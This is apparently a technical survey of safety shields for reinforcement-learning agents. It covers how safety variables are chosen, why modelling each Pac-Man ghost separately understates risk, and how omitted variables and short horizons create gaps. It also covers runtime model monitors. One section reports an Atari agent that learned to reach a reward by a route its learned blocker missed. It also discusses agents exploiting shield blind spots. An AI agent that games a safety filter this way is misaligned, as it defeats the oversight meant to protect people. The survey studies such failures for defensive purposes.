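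If images show the variables that affect safety, a policy that works from them may be nearly as safe as one that receives the true state variables. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares two such policies from 250 starting states where an exact controller could guarantee safety. The image-based policy kept the robot safe in 240 cases, and the state-based policy did so in 246.

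Other researchers use a network to make predictions but choose the safety variables themselves. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the results of parking manoeuvres from camera images. Two further networks convert its output into physical quantities: the vehicle's motion and the location of unsafe areas. The shield adds a margin based on measured errors in the motion predictions, then checks whether the vehicle would collide, leave the workspace or jackknife. For a tractor with a trailer, the shield reduced the share of unsafe runs from 34.4% to 0% and raised the success rate from 60.4% to 82.3%. Kim and colleagues assume that the unsafe areas don't move while the shield looks ahead, so the model leaves out the movement of a pedestrian walking behind the trailer.

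### How much the choice matters

No published study appears to compare expert selection, dependency closure and learning on the same task. Narrower comparisons exist, and some of the differences are very large.

Brorholt and colleagues compared different pairs of variables for a controller that has to keep a ball bouncing. The controller can hit the ball downwards only when it is at least 4 metres high. With height and velocity, the model needed 520,000 cells and took 19 minutes to compute. With mechanical energy and velocity, it needed only 650 cells and took 1.3 seconds, because energy stays constant while the ball is in free flight. With energy and height, the shield marked every cell unsafe. Those two values determine the ball's speed, but not whether it is rising or falling.

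Yang and colleagues varied the number of facts in a Pac-Man-style game. To look further ahead, the program needs to know whether there is a ghost in more of the surrounding cells:

| Steps ahead | Cells with a sensor | Time per evaluation | Violations (relative scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 seconds | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.08 seconds | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.66 seconds | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 27.39 seconds | Not reported |

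The extra facts reduced violations, but the second step of lookahead helped more than the third, and the computation required grew quickly. The experiment added sensors and looked further ahead at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three learned latent states for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle. The first came from a world model trained for planning without safety labels, the second from joint training for planning and safety, and the third from a separate network trained only on safety labels. The researchers divided each latent space into cells and adjusted the filter built on each to miss the same share of hazards. For most of the miss rates tested, the safety-only filter refused the fewest safe actions, and in the main comparison it refused about half as many as each of the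 others. A filter can't separate a safe action from a hazard in the same cell, and this affected almost every safe action in the first two latent spaces but fewer than half in the safety-only one.

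## Can each adversary be modelled separately and distant ones ignored?

Even with the right variables, a safety model grows quickly with the number of moving objects. In a maze with 60 open cells, there are 60⁵ ways to place Pac-Man and four ghosts. Recording whose turn it is brings the total to about 3.9 billion states. Jansen and colleagues shrink such models further by analysing each ghost as if it were the only one, and by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, which lets them drop ghosts too far away to arrive in time.

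### Combining the risks from single ghosts

A model of Pac-Man and one ghost has 60 × 60 × 2 = 7,200 states, so four of them have only 28,800 in total. For each ghost i, a model checker computes pᵢ, the minimal risk if that ghost were alone in the maze. Jansen and colleagues then combine these numbers by inclusion and exclusion, the rule for the probability that at least one of several events happens. For two independent events it gives

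p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

so two ghosts with a risk of 10% each give 19% together.

The rule can multiply p₁ by p₂ only if the events are independent. Jansen and colleagues argue that they are, and Könighofer gives the same reason. They are right for a fixed route in their model, because each ghost reacts only to its own position and Pac-Man's. But p₁ is the risk of the best plan against the first ghost and p₂ is the risk of the best plan against the second, and Pac-Man can't follow both plans if they differ.

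### A corridor with a ghost on each side

Suppose a corridor has nine cells and an exit beyond each end. Pac-Man is in cell 5 and the ghosts are in cells 1 and 9. In each round Pac-Man moves one cell or waits, and then each ghost moves one cell towards him.

| Plan | Risk from the left ghost alone | Risk from the right ghost alone | Risk from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
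| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum over plans | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined estimate uses the two zeros in the bottom row and gives 0 + 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, but Pac-Man is certain to be caught. One zero assumes he runs right and the other assumes he runs left, and he cannot do both.

The ghosts in this example move independently, since neither reacts to the other. Adding chance doesn't correct the estimate either. If each ghost independently chases Pac-Man with probability 0.5 and otherwise vanishes, he can wait one round to see which ghosts are coming, and he is caught only if both come. The true minimal risk is 0.25, but the estimate is still 0.

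As long as Pac-Man's own moves have certain outcomes, as they do in Jansen and colleagues' model, the estimate is never too high. Write S₁ and S₂ for the best chances of surviving each ghost alone, and S for the best chance of surviving both. Suppose that S ≤ S₁S₂ holds everywhere with h − 1 steps left. After any given move by Pac-Man, the ghosts' next positions are independent, so the average of the product S₁S₂ over those positions is the product of the two averages. Neither average can exceed the best survival chance with h steps left, so S ≤ S₁S₂ holds for h steps too. The true risk is therefore at least 1 − S₁S₂, which is the estimate. Any error understates the danger, whereas the over-approximations described earlier err on the safe side. (If Pac-Man could slip, the error could also go the other way. A 10% chance of slipping into a cell where both ghosts would catch him counts as 19%.)

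In the corridor, the lowest estimated risk among Pac-Man's moves stays at 0 until a ghost stands on each side of him, and then it jumps to 1. A model with both ghosts shows from the start that he will be caught within four rounds. No shield can save him once he is in the corridor, but the difference matters before he enters. If a one-way door leads into the corridor, a shield that models the ghosts separately will let him go through it.

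Modelling each ghost separately may be part of the reason three or four ghosts could surround the shielded Pac-Man. Jansen and colleagues attribute these encirclements to the 10-step horizon, but a separate analysis of each ghost can miss an encirclement that takes only four steps, and a longer horizon wouldn't fix that. They used both simplifications and report no comparison with a joint model, so how much each contributed is unknown.

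Aviation researchers have long known about this problem. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) points out that avoiding one aircraft may create a conflict with another. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the optimal solution would need a single model with all the intruders. It approximates that solution by scoring each manoeuvre against every intruder separately and keeping the worst score. This fails in the same way in the corridor, because both separate risks are zero and so the worst is also zero. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also computes a value for each object as if it were alone, calls the combined result a low-fidelity approximation.

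The issue is still open in robotics. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as the main limitation of its method, which may accept situations where the robot could evade any single obstacle but the obstacles together block every way out. It suggests learning to combine the obstacles in a way that comes closer to the joint value.

A sound alternative is to fix the plan before combining the risks. For each plan π, let rᵢ(π) be the risk from ghost i if Pac-Man follows π. The two calculations are

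- separate minima: 1 − (1 − min r₁(π)) · (1 − min r₂(π)),
- one shared plan: min [1 − (1 − r₁(π)) · (1 − r₂(π))],

where each minimum runs over plans. If the plans are fixed routes, the second result is the real risk of a route Pac-Man can take, so it can't be too low. It may be too high, because a fixed route doesn't react to what the ghosts do. In the version where each ghost may vanish, the best fixed route has a risk of 0.5, twice the true minimum.

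Another option is to model ghosts jointly only when they are close enough to trap Pac-Man together. In the 60-cell maze, two ghosts need 60³ × 3 = 648,000 states, which is within the roughly one million that Jansen and colleagues' model checker handled at a time. Three ghosts need almost 52 million.

### When a distant adversary can be dropped

Dropping a ghost because of its distance is much safer than analysing it separately. If Pac-Man moves at most u cells per round and the ghost at most w, they can't meet within h rounds when the distance between them is more than

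h · (u + w).

Over 10 rounds in which the agent and a ghost each move at most one cell per round, a ghost that starts more than 20 cells away can be ignored. Its risk is 0 under every plan, not just the best one, so the problem in the corridor can't arise.

Ignoring distant adversaries gives exact results for the chosen horizon under two conditions. First, the distance must be the length of the shortest path the ghost could take, including any tunnel between opposite sides of the maze. Second, the distant adversary must not affect how nearer ones move within the horizon. Jansen and colleagues' ghosts meet the second condition because they don't react to one another. A distant forklift would violate it by radioing others to clear its path.

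### What a short horizon misses

A finite horizon makes the model smaller and limits the effect of errors in the ghost models, since these errors accumulate over longer predictions, as Jansen and colleagues note. But a plan that is safe for 10 steps may lead to a state with no safe way to continue.

Suppose Pac-Man is at the mouth of a dead end 12 cells deep, and a ghost three cells behind follows him at the same speed. If he goes in, he reaches the end after 12 rounds and the ghost catches him in round 15. With a horizon of 10, the shield calculates a risk of 0 and lets him in. Five rounds later, the capture falls within the horizon and the risk rises to 1, but the ghost now blocks the way out.

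In the notation of the drone example, x(s, h) = 0 means that some action leads only to states with x(s′, h − 1) = 0. At the next step the shield again needs h safe steps, which aren't guaranteed to exist. A worst-case shield avoids this problem because the agent can always stay inside its winning region.

A shield that looks only a short way ahead can still guarantee that an agent stays safe indefinitely if it always leaves a way back to safe states. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes one such method, called model-predictive shielding. It needs a backup policy and a set of states from which that policy is known to be safe. The shield simulates the agent's next action, allows it if the resulting state is in the set, and otherwise switches to the backup policy. The versions the paper discusses assume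 a deterministic environment.

### Analysing decisions as they come up

Jansen and colleagues computed their shields in advance, whereas online shielding computes them while the agent is running. As the agent travels down a corridor, the software models the situations the agent could face at the next junction and for a fixed number of steps afterwards. It calculates the risk of each exit before the agent arrives, so it doesn't have to analyse situations the agent never approaches.

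The shield's developers tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut off the other. The model includes both snakes and their bodies. The first calculation averages over the places the opponent might have reached by the time the agent arrives. If the opponent picks a corridor in the meantime, the shield can recalculate using that choice.

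In 200 measurements at each horizon, calculations that looked up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent never lost a training game to a collision. It won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still on, compared with 54 for an agent that had neither trained nor played with one.

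The shield has to stay on after training here too. In most of the deep reinforcement learning experiments, agents trained with a shield collided more often once it was removed than agents trained without one. This happened even when training included a penalty for every action the shield blocked.

Online shielding makes it more practical to model nearby adversaries together, but each additional adversary still multiplies the number of states. The method also has no upper limit on its computation time, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer, such as a forklift that can stop before a crossing, and not an aircraft in flight.

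### Dividing the map between several shields

If the system also controls the other moving objects, as in a fleet of robots, the shields can restrict all of them. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first tried a single shield that checks the agents' joint action and changes as few individual actions as possible. They couldn't compute it for more than two agents on their grid maps.

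The factored shields divide the map into blocks, such as squares of 3×3 cells, and each shield is responsible for the agents in its block. To cross a border, an agent needs both blocks' shields to approve the move. If either refuses, the agent stays where it is. The current block's shield accounts for a possible refusal and keeps other agents out of the departing agent's cell until it has left. Each shield considers all the agents in its block jointly, so it can detect when two are about to trap a third.

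In two navigation tasks with four agents each, shielded agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Unshielded agents had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other. However, waiting at borders can reduce reward. On one of four maps with two agents, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with the single shield, although the difference was less than 5 points on the other three.

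ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the maps by hand, and their method relies on a safe default action such as standing still. Brorholt and colleagues say the method saves little computation unless agents rarely interact, because a crowded block needs a large joint model. They also discuss a later variant that merges the shields of nearby agents as needed. This variant checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it has the same gap as other short-horizon shields.

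### Letting one shield rely on another

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield, which observes only part of the state and doesn't communicate with the other shields while the system runs. One of their examples is a line of ten cars. The environment controls the front car, and each of the other nine has an agent that chooses its acceleration once a second. The gaps between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

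Each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Most of the cars can't have a shield based on this information alone, because the car behind might crash into them. Both cars would then stop and could no longer control the gap ahead. Seeing the car behind wouldn't help, since the agent still couldn't prevent the crash.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard technique for proving that a system with many parts is correct. The designer orders the agents and gives each a safety property to guarantee. The shield for agent i may assume that agents 1 to i − 1 keep their guarantees, so its model leaves out whatever they rule out. In the line of cars, agent 1 drives the last car and assumes nothing. Its shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, that car's shield assumes this guarantee holds, and so on up the line. The fixed order prevents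 circular arguments in which two agents are each assumed safe because the other will brake.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shields together enforce the global property if they are compatible, meaning that in every state some joint action satisfies all of them. In the line of cars, each shield restricts a different car, so their restrictions don't conflict. Separate shields against Pac-Man's two ghosts would both restrict Pac-Man. With the ghosts in cells 4 and 6, one shield would allow only a move right and the other only a move left. Checking compatibility reveals this conflict, which the combined probability estimate does not show until it is too late.

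The proof also requires each shield to treat what its agent sees as safe only if it is safe for every possible value of what the agent can't see. Suppose two robots that can't see each other share a passage that is dangerous only when both are inside. If each shield let its robot in because being inside is sometimes safe, both could enter at once. Under the stricter rule, both have to stay out. If the first robot is guaranteed to stay out, the second can use the passage freely.

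The savings in computation are large:

| Task | One shield for all agents | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, gaps below 50 metres | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Three cars, gaps below 200 metres | Less than 3% complete after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| Chemical plant with ten storage units | Infeasible | Less than 1 second |

The 6.5-second shield also works for the line of ten cars, because every agent can use a copy of it. There were no violations in tests. The agents aimed to keep the gaps small, and their total score was 26,435 (lower is better), compared with 71,871 for shielded agents that acted at random. The best unshielded agents scored 16,854, but did so by driving so close together that they risked a crash.

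Finding suitable guarantees is still manual work, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. Könighofer and colleagues add that most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve them in general. The method also needs agents with their own shields, which ghosts and pedestrians don't have. A designer can still assume that a ghost never leaves its half of the maze, which makes the shield smaller and more permissive, but nothing in the system keeps the ghost there.

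## What goes wrong when a variable left out of the model affects safety?

As in the earlier example, a warehouse robot's load affects how quickly the robot can stop. A designer could easily leave the load out of the safety model, because it matters for the reward and doesn't appear in the rule "never hit the cart". The following example, with invented figures, shows what can happen as a result.

### A crossing that is safe only for an empty robot

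The robot can shorten its route by crossing in front of a moving cart. Crossing causes a collision with probability 0.02 when the robot is empty and 0.20 when it is loaded. The risk threshold is 0.05, so a shield whose model included the load would let the empty robot cross and stop the loaded one.

Suppose that the safety model omits the load and that the designer estimates the risk from recorded runs in which the robot was loaded 10% of the time. The estimate is

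0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038.

This is below the threshold, so the shield always allows the crossing. The loaded robot then runs four times the permitted risk.

Checking the model against the recorded runs wouldn't reveal the problem. Among 1,000 recorded crossings there would be about 38 collisions, exactly as the model predicts, even though about 20 would come from the 100 crossings with a load. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. With 10,000 crossings, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.034 to 0.042, which excludes both the empty robot's real risk and the loaded robot's. The error arises because the model merges two states with different transition probabilities, which breaks the condition for an exact quotient.

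### Learning changes how often the robot is loaded

The robot in the recorded runs had not yet learned its job, so it rarely picked anything up. During training it earns a reward for each delivery and learns to carry parcels. If q is the share of crossings it makes with a load, the average risk of a crossing is

0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q = 0.02 + 0.18q.

| Share of crossings with a load | Average risk | Collisions per 1,000 crossings |
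|---|---|---|
| 10% (recorded runs) | 0.038 | 38 |
| 16.7% | 0.050 | 50 |
| 60% (after training) | 0.128 | 128 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 200 |

When 60% of crossings are with a load, the average risk is more than three times the estimate. It passes the threshold much earlier, once one crossing in six is with a load. The model was accurate for the old data and became wrong because the agent learned to behave differently, while the robot's brakes, the cart and the floor stayed the same.

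An agent is especially likely to change the variables left out of a safety model. Designers mostly leave out variables that matter only for the reward, and the agent learns to change those to earn more reward.

A penalty for collisions might correct the agent's behaviour, but only if it is large enough. In the warehouse experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the learning algorithm received an input for whether the forklift was loaded, but the shield did not. They describe no effect of the load on how the forklift moves, so the omission was probably harmless there. That experiment gave 20 points for a delivery and −500 for a collision. With those rewards, a loaded crossing in the example would lose 0.20 × 500 = 100 points on average, and an agent that could observe its load would learn to avoid it after a number of collisions. With a penalty of 50 points, the average loss would be 10, and a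 crossing that saved a delivery would still be worth making.

Some designs, such as the one in *FAITH* (2026), add no safety penalty to the reward, so that the agent doesn't have to trade off safety against task performance. *FAITH* instead uses a learned safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions as a shield does. If such a filter failed to detect the danger of a loaded crossing, nothing in the reward would directly discourage the agent from making it.

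### Four kinds of failure

In the loaded robot example, the model includes the right outcomes but gives one of them too low a probability. Such an error changes the shield's decisions only if the estimated risk and the real risk are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the loaded robot's real risk were 0.04, a shield would allow the crossing whether or not its model included the load.

A worst-case shield doesn't use probabilities, so it can't fail in this way, but it can fail if the model treats a possible transition as impossible. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second on level track. It then needs 20² / (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. On a slope that cancels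 half the braking, it needs 400 metres. A shield whose model left out the slope would let the train wait until 200 metres before the stopping point to brake, and the train would pass that point at about 14 metres per second. No risk threshold would prevent this, because the model gives the outcome a probability of 0.

Learning the probabilities during training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates only the probabilities of transitions in a graph that the designer supplies, and it assumes that this graph is correct.

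A model can also predict every movement correctly and still label an unsafe state as safe. Suppose robots must not bring flammable goods within 3 metres of a welding station. The safety of a position near the station then depends on the robot's load, even if the load doesn't affect how the robot moves. A model that omits the load has to give each position a single label. If it labels positions near the station as safe, the shield lets a robot carry paint thinner up to the welders. An incident log that used the same labels would not record this as a violation.

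The fourth failure is needless blocking of safe actions. In the crossing example, this could happen if the designer tries to correct the model by estimating the risk again after training. No single estimate is right for both loaded and empty robots, and the new one, 0.128, makes the shield block every crossing, including those of an empty robot, whose risk is 0.02.

Mixing old data with new doesn't help when the model lacks a relevant variable. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe steps in its training data so that its filter still covers dangers the agent no longer encounters. This works if the filter receives the relevant variables, as FAITH's does when they are in the agent's state. But in the crossing example, an equal mix of old and new crossings gives an estimate of 0.083, which again fits neither the empty nor the loaded robot.

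Needless blocking also occurs when a designer handles an unknown variable cautiously. A train shield that always assumes the steepest possible slope is safe, but it makes the train in the example start braking 400 metres before the stopping point even on level track. Feng and colleagues measured what such caution costs. They compared a shield that used fixed worst-case assumptions with one that relaxed its limits as measurements came in:

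| Task | What the fixed shield has to assume the worst about | Score without a shield | Score with the fixed shield | Score with the adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | Slope of the track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | Slope of the track | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | Position of the bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
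| Aircraft meeting another aircraft | Whether the other pilot also follows the avoidance rules | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, while the unshielded agents crashed between about 100 and 1,000 times during training. The fixed shield's lower scores therefore come from missing information, not from the safety requirement itself. In the river task, the agent couldn't learn to cross at all, since any point on the bank might have had water in front of it. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that a shield built on wrong assumptions may keep an agent from ever completing its task.

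### The rules of arcade Pac-Man

Most shielding papers that use Pac-Man leave the dots out of the safety model. In the original arcade game this would be a mistake, because the dots affect the danger in several ways. Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, documents the game's rules from its disassembled code. On the first level, a model that contained only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts could go wrong as follows:

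| Arcade rule | Effect on the danger | Possible failure of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man stops for 1/60 of a second at each dot | A ghost behind him can catch up in a corridor full of dots, but not in an empty one | A capture thought impossible |
| One ghost speeds up when 20 dots are left, and again when 10 are left | It ends up faster than Pac-Man | Probability of capture too low |
| Two ghosts normally stay in their pen until Pac-Man has eaten 30 and 90 dots | The number of ghosts in the maze grows | A ghost leaving the pen thought impossible |
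| A power pellet makes the ghosts slow and edible for a few seconds | Contact is harmless, then fatal again | Unsafe states labelled safe, or needless blocking |

The slowdown is small but enough to reverse the result of a chase. Pac-Man's usual speed on the first level is 80% of the game's maximum, and the ghosts move at 75%, so in an empty corridor he pulls one tile further ahead of a pursuing ghost for every 16 tiles he travels. While he eats dots, his speed averages about 71%, and the ghost gains about one tile for every 18 he travels. A model fitted to chases through empty corridors would wrongly predict that he can always outrun the ghost.

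If the model leaves out the effect of power pellets, the shield can be too strict or too permissive, depending on how the designer labels contact with a ghost. If the model treats contact as always fatal, the shield is safe but prevents Pac-Man from eating ghosts. On the early levels, eating all four ghosts after each of the four pellets is worth 12,000 points, compared with 2,600 for all the dots and pellets in the maze. If the model treats contact as harmless, the shield lets Pac-Man run into ghosts that have recovered. Adding a variable for whether the ghosts are edible wouldn't be enough, because the shield also needs to account for how soon the effect will end.

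As an agent learns, it can reach situations where an omitted variable matters, as with the ghost that speeds up. The maze starts with 244 dots, and an untrained agent will rarely survive until only 20 are left, when the ghost gets faster. The unshielded agents trained by Jansen and colleagues hardly ever cleared their mazes. Recordings of such agents would contain almost no examples of the faster ghost, but an agent that had learned to clear the maze would meet it in every game.

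The model also omits the timer that switches the ghosts between chasing Pac-Man and retreating to the corners, so the same positions can lead to different moves. One ghost chooses its target partly by where another ghost is, which violates the assumption of independent movement that researchers use to analyse ghosts separately.

The versions of Pac-Man in shielding papers are simpler than the arcade game. Jansen and colleagues mention dots and ghosts but neither power pellets nor changes of speed, and in their safety model every character moves one step per turn. Their experiments use a Pac-Man environment from the University of California, Berkeley, and they don't discuss whether it has other rules that affect safety. In the game used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the ghost's movement doesn't depend on the coins. Leaving out the dots is sound for games with the rules these papers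 describe. The papers' results don't apply to the arcade game, where a shield's model would need to include at least the number of dots left and the time remaining on a power pellet.

### Violation rates when the model is wrong

No published experiment appears to remove a safety-relevant variable from an otherwise exact shield and measure the violation rate before and after the agent learns its task. In one of the closest, a race-track experiment by Yang and colleagues, a conventional shield that couldn't sense the car's inertia did worse than no shield. Leaving out a variable can therefore make a shield counterproductive.

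*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports results for a shield whose model uses estimated probabilities. In one task, an aircraft must keep its distance from another that changes altitude at random. With a threshold of 5%, the trained agent still had an unsafe encounter in 8.3% of episodes. Part of the excess may arise because the threshold applies to each decision separately. The researchers also found that the way the agent's experience shaped the model contributed to the excess.

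Their shield uses the worst value in each probability's interval. Suppose a familiar route has a real risk of 8% and an interval from 6% to 10%, while a route the agent has hardly tried has a real risk of 4% and an interval from 0% to 30%. The shield compares 10% with 30%. Since neither meets the threshold, it falls back on the familiar route, which looks safer. The agent then collects more data there. The researchers observed this pattern in the aircraft task, where profitable states came to look safer because the agent visited them more often.

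Updating the model every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9% for the aircraft, and from 0% to 8.2% in a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. These models included all the relevant variables, so the experiments don't measure the effect of leaving one out. But they show that a model fitted to an agent's own experience depends on where the agent chooses to go, and that refitting it more often is not a reliable remedy.

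The same paper varied how far ahead the shield looked, which determines how much of the future the model leaves out. In a task called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a risk at every step, and then follows its choice for 100 steps. In the gravity task, the risk also builds up over time. The share of unsafe episodes after training was:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity well |
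|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

With a short lookahead, the shield treated the start of the dangerous road as safe. The agents averaged 9.57 points on the dangerous road and 5.12 on the safe one, so they had a strong incentive to take the dangerous one.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested physical variables that an agent can't observe directly. They simulated two kinds of robot and changed gravity and the robots' mass, friction, inertia and damping between episodes. These values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. The final tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5. Although the six comparison methods received the true values as inputs, some stayed safe only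 by giving up much of their reward, and the others became erratic. A shield that inferred the dynamics from recent movements did better, especially when combined with a training method that discouraged risky actions.

We can learn little from these results about how a conventional shield would fail, because none of the comparison methods used a shield computed from a formal model. The final tests also had more obstacles than training, so the change in physical variables wasn't the only difficulty. Kwon and colleagues trained their prediction network on 1,000 episodes recorded with another agent. They warn that the probabilistic guarantee can create "false confidence" if such data cover extreme conditions poorly.

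### Do agents exploit a shield's blind spots?

If the shield allows a dangerous action that earns more reward than the alternatives, an agent can learn to take it through ordinary trial and error, even without any representation of the shield.

*Trial without Error* (2017) describes this problem in a neural network that learned from human labels which actions to block in the Atari game Road Runner. The agent could raise its score by getting killed, and the network at first prevented this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could walk along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The network presumably failed to block this because the top of the screen looks different from the rest. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network, which reduced the death rate by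 a factor of 20.

No published report appears to describe an agent discovering and exploiting a gap in a shield computed from a formal model. The crossroads task comes close, since the agents took a profitable road whose danger lay beyond the shield's horizon. But unshielded agents took the same road, so the shield only failed to stop what the agents would have done anyway. The loaded robot wouldn't be a clear case either, because it carries parcels for the reward and would do so with any shield.

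The lack of reports of agents exploiting an omission in a shield's model is only weak evidence that this is rare. In many experiments with formal shields, the model exactly matches the safety-relevant part of the simulator, so there is no omission to exploit. A convincing test would need a shield with a known omission and an agent that could get more reward by exploiting it.

Feng and colleagues designed their agent to prevent one way of exploiting the shield. The agent can learn when to combine measurements into a new estimate of, for example, the slope of a track. If it could read the measurements first, it could select only those that made the slope look gentle, and the shield would then allow it to go faster than is safe. The agent is therefore told which measurements are available but not their values. Feng and colleagues don't report that an agent ever behaved this way.

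Experiments that removed shields after training provide better evidence for a different problem, the agent's dependence on the shield. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) attributes this dependence to training the agent in a protected environment instead of the real one. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the effect was especially large for a snake whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. A blind spot is like a partial removal of the shield. The agent can learn from collisions there, but it has had little chance to learn from similar dangers elsewhere because the shield blocked them.

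## How can a missing variable be noticed while the agent runs?

A missing variable can become apparent when the environment does something that the safety model rules out. In the water tank game, such an event leads to the single state that represents all the agent's outright wins, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state.

### What the shield does in the paradise state

The paradise state belongs to the winning region W, and every action taken there leads back to it. In the earlier notation, the set of allowed actions is therefore

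λ(paradise, l) = {a : δ(paradise, l, a) ∈ W} = all actions

for every label l. After the first impossible event, the shield therefore blocks nothing for the rest of the run.

Suppose the pipe delivers 2.5 litres a second instead of the assumed maximum of 2, nobody is drawing water, and the agent opens the valve at 93 litres. The level is 95.5 litres after one second and 98 after two. The automaton tracks only which one-litre band the level is in. A rise from band 93 to band 95 is possible at 2 litres a second, so the automaton accepts the first step. A rise from band 95 to band 98 is not possible, so the second step takes the game to the paradise state. The agent now has to close the valve to prevent an overflow a second later, but the shield would also let it keep the valve open.

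This rule makes sense for computing the shield, because the environment player in the game may choose any label, including impossible ones. If an impossible label counted as a loss for the agent, the environment could win from any state by making the level jump to 100 litres, so the winning region would be empty and no shield would exist. The correctness proof still holds with the rule, since it covers only tanks that conform to the abstraction.

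The rule removes all restrictions just when the agent's situation has become less predictable. But the same event can serve as an alarm. If the sensors are working, the abstraction must be wrong, because no tank that conforms to it could have produced those readings. An engineer could make the shield switch to a fallback action instead of allowing every action. Closing the valve would stop the level at 98 litres. It would also break the requirement that each setting last three seconds, but that requirement only protects the valve from wear.

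The alarm would not have gone off, however, if someone had been drawing 1 litre a second. The level would then have risen by only 1.5 litres a second, and the automaton would have accepted every step. The wrong limit would have gone unnoticed until the tap was closed.

### Checking each step against a physical model

A safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as the model fits that machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a proof about a bouncing ball, which wouldn't make any car safer if someone renamed its file "car" and ran the proof again.

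*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to check during operation whether a model fits the real system. The method starts with a model that combines a controller's choices with differential equations for the physics, and a proof that the controller is safe in this model. A theorem prover then derives a formula that a computer can evaluate on two consecutive sensor readings. If the formula is true, the change from the first reading to the second is consistent with the model.

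Their example is also a water tank. The controller chooses a net flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the level must not exceed m. If x and x⁺ are the levels at two consecutive readings and t is the time between them, the main conditions are

x⁺ = x + f · t, −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The check on the level is called a model monitor, and an unmodelled leak or inflow would make it fail. The limit on f can also serve as a separate controller monitor, which rejects an unsafe choice before the valve moves. In four case studies, including cruise control and a ground robot, the software took 0.3 to 23 seconds to derive the controller monitor.

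The model monitor can react before the level passes m, although it has to wait for a reading. Monitoring the safety property itself would be simpler, but that alarm would sound only when the level passes m, which is too late. In a simulation with m = 1 and a reading every 2 seconds, Mitsch and Platzer added an unexpected inflow of 0.05 a second between seconds 12 and 14. The monitor detected it at second 14. The extra water had by then raised the level by 0.1, a tenth of the tank's capacity, but the level was low enough for the fallback action to keep the tank safe. If the controller had chosen the largest flow the model allows, which fills the tank exactly by the next reading, the extra inflow would have made the tank overflow before the alarm.

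To prevent this, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the system would stay safe until the next reading even if the physics deviated by a given amount. For an extra inflow of up to δ, the controller has to choose

f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ.

A runtime monitor can guarantee that the fallback starts in time only if the system's deviation from the model has a known bound. Without one, the system could become unsafe between two readings whatever the controller did. The designer therefore still has to bound the effect of variables the model leaves out.

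Real sensors are also noisy, so the measured level almost never equals x + f · t exactly. The monitor needs some tolerance to avoid constant alarms, and it can't detect a missing variable whose effect stays within that tolerance.

### Letting the agent act outside the proof

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, apply these monitors to a learning agent. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, repeats two steps:

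1. Check whether the model can explain the last transition.
2. If it can, let the agent choose among the actions that the proof covers. Otherwise, let it choose any action.

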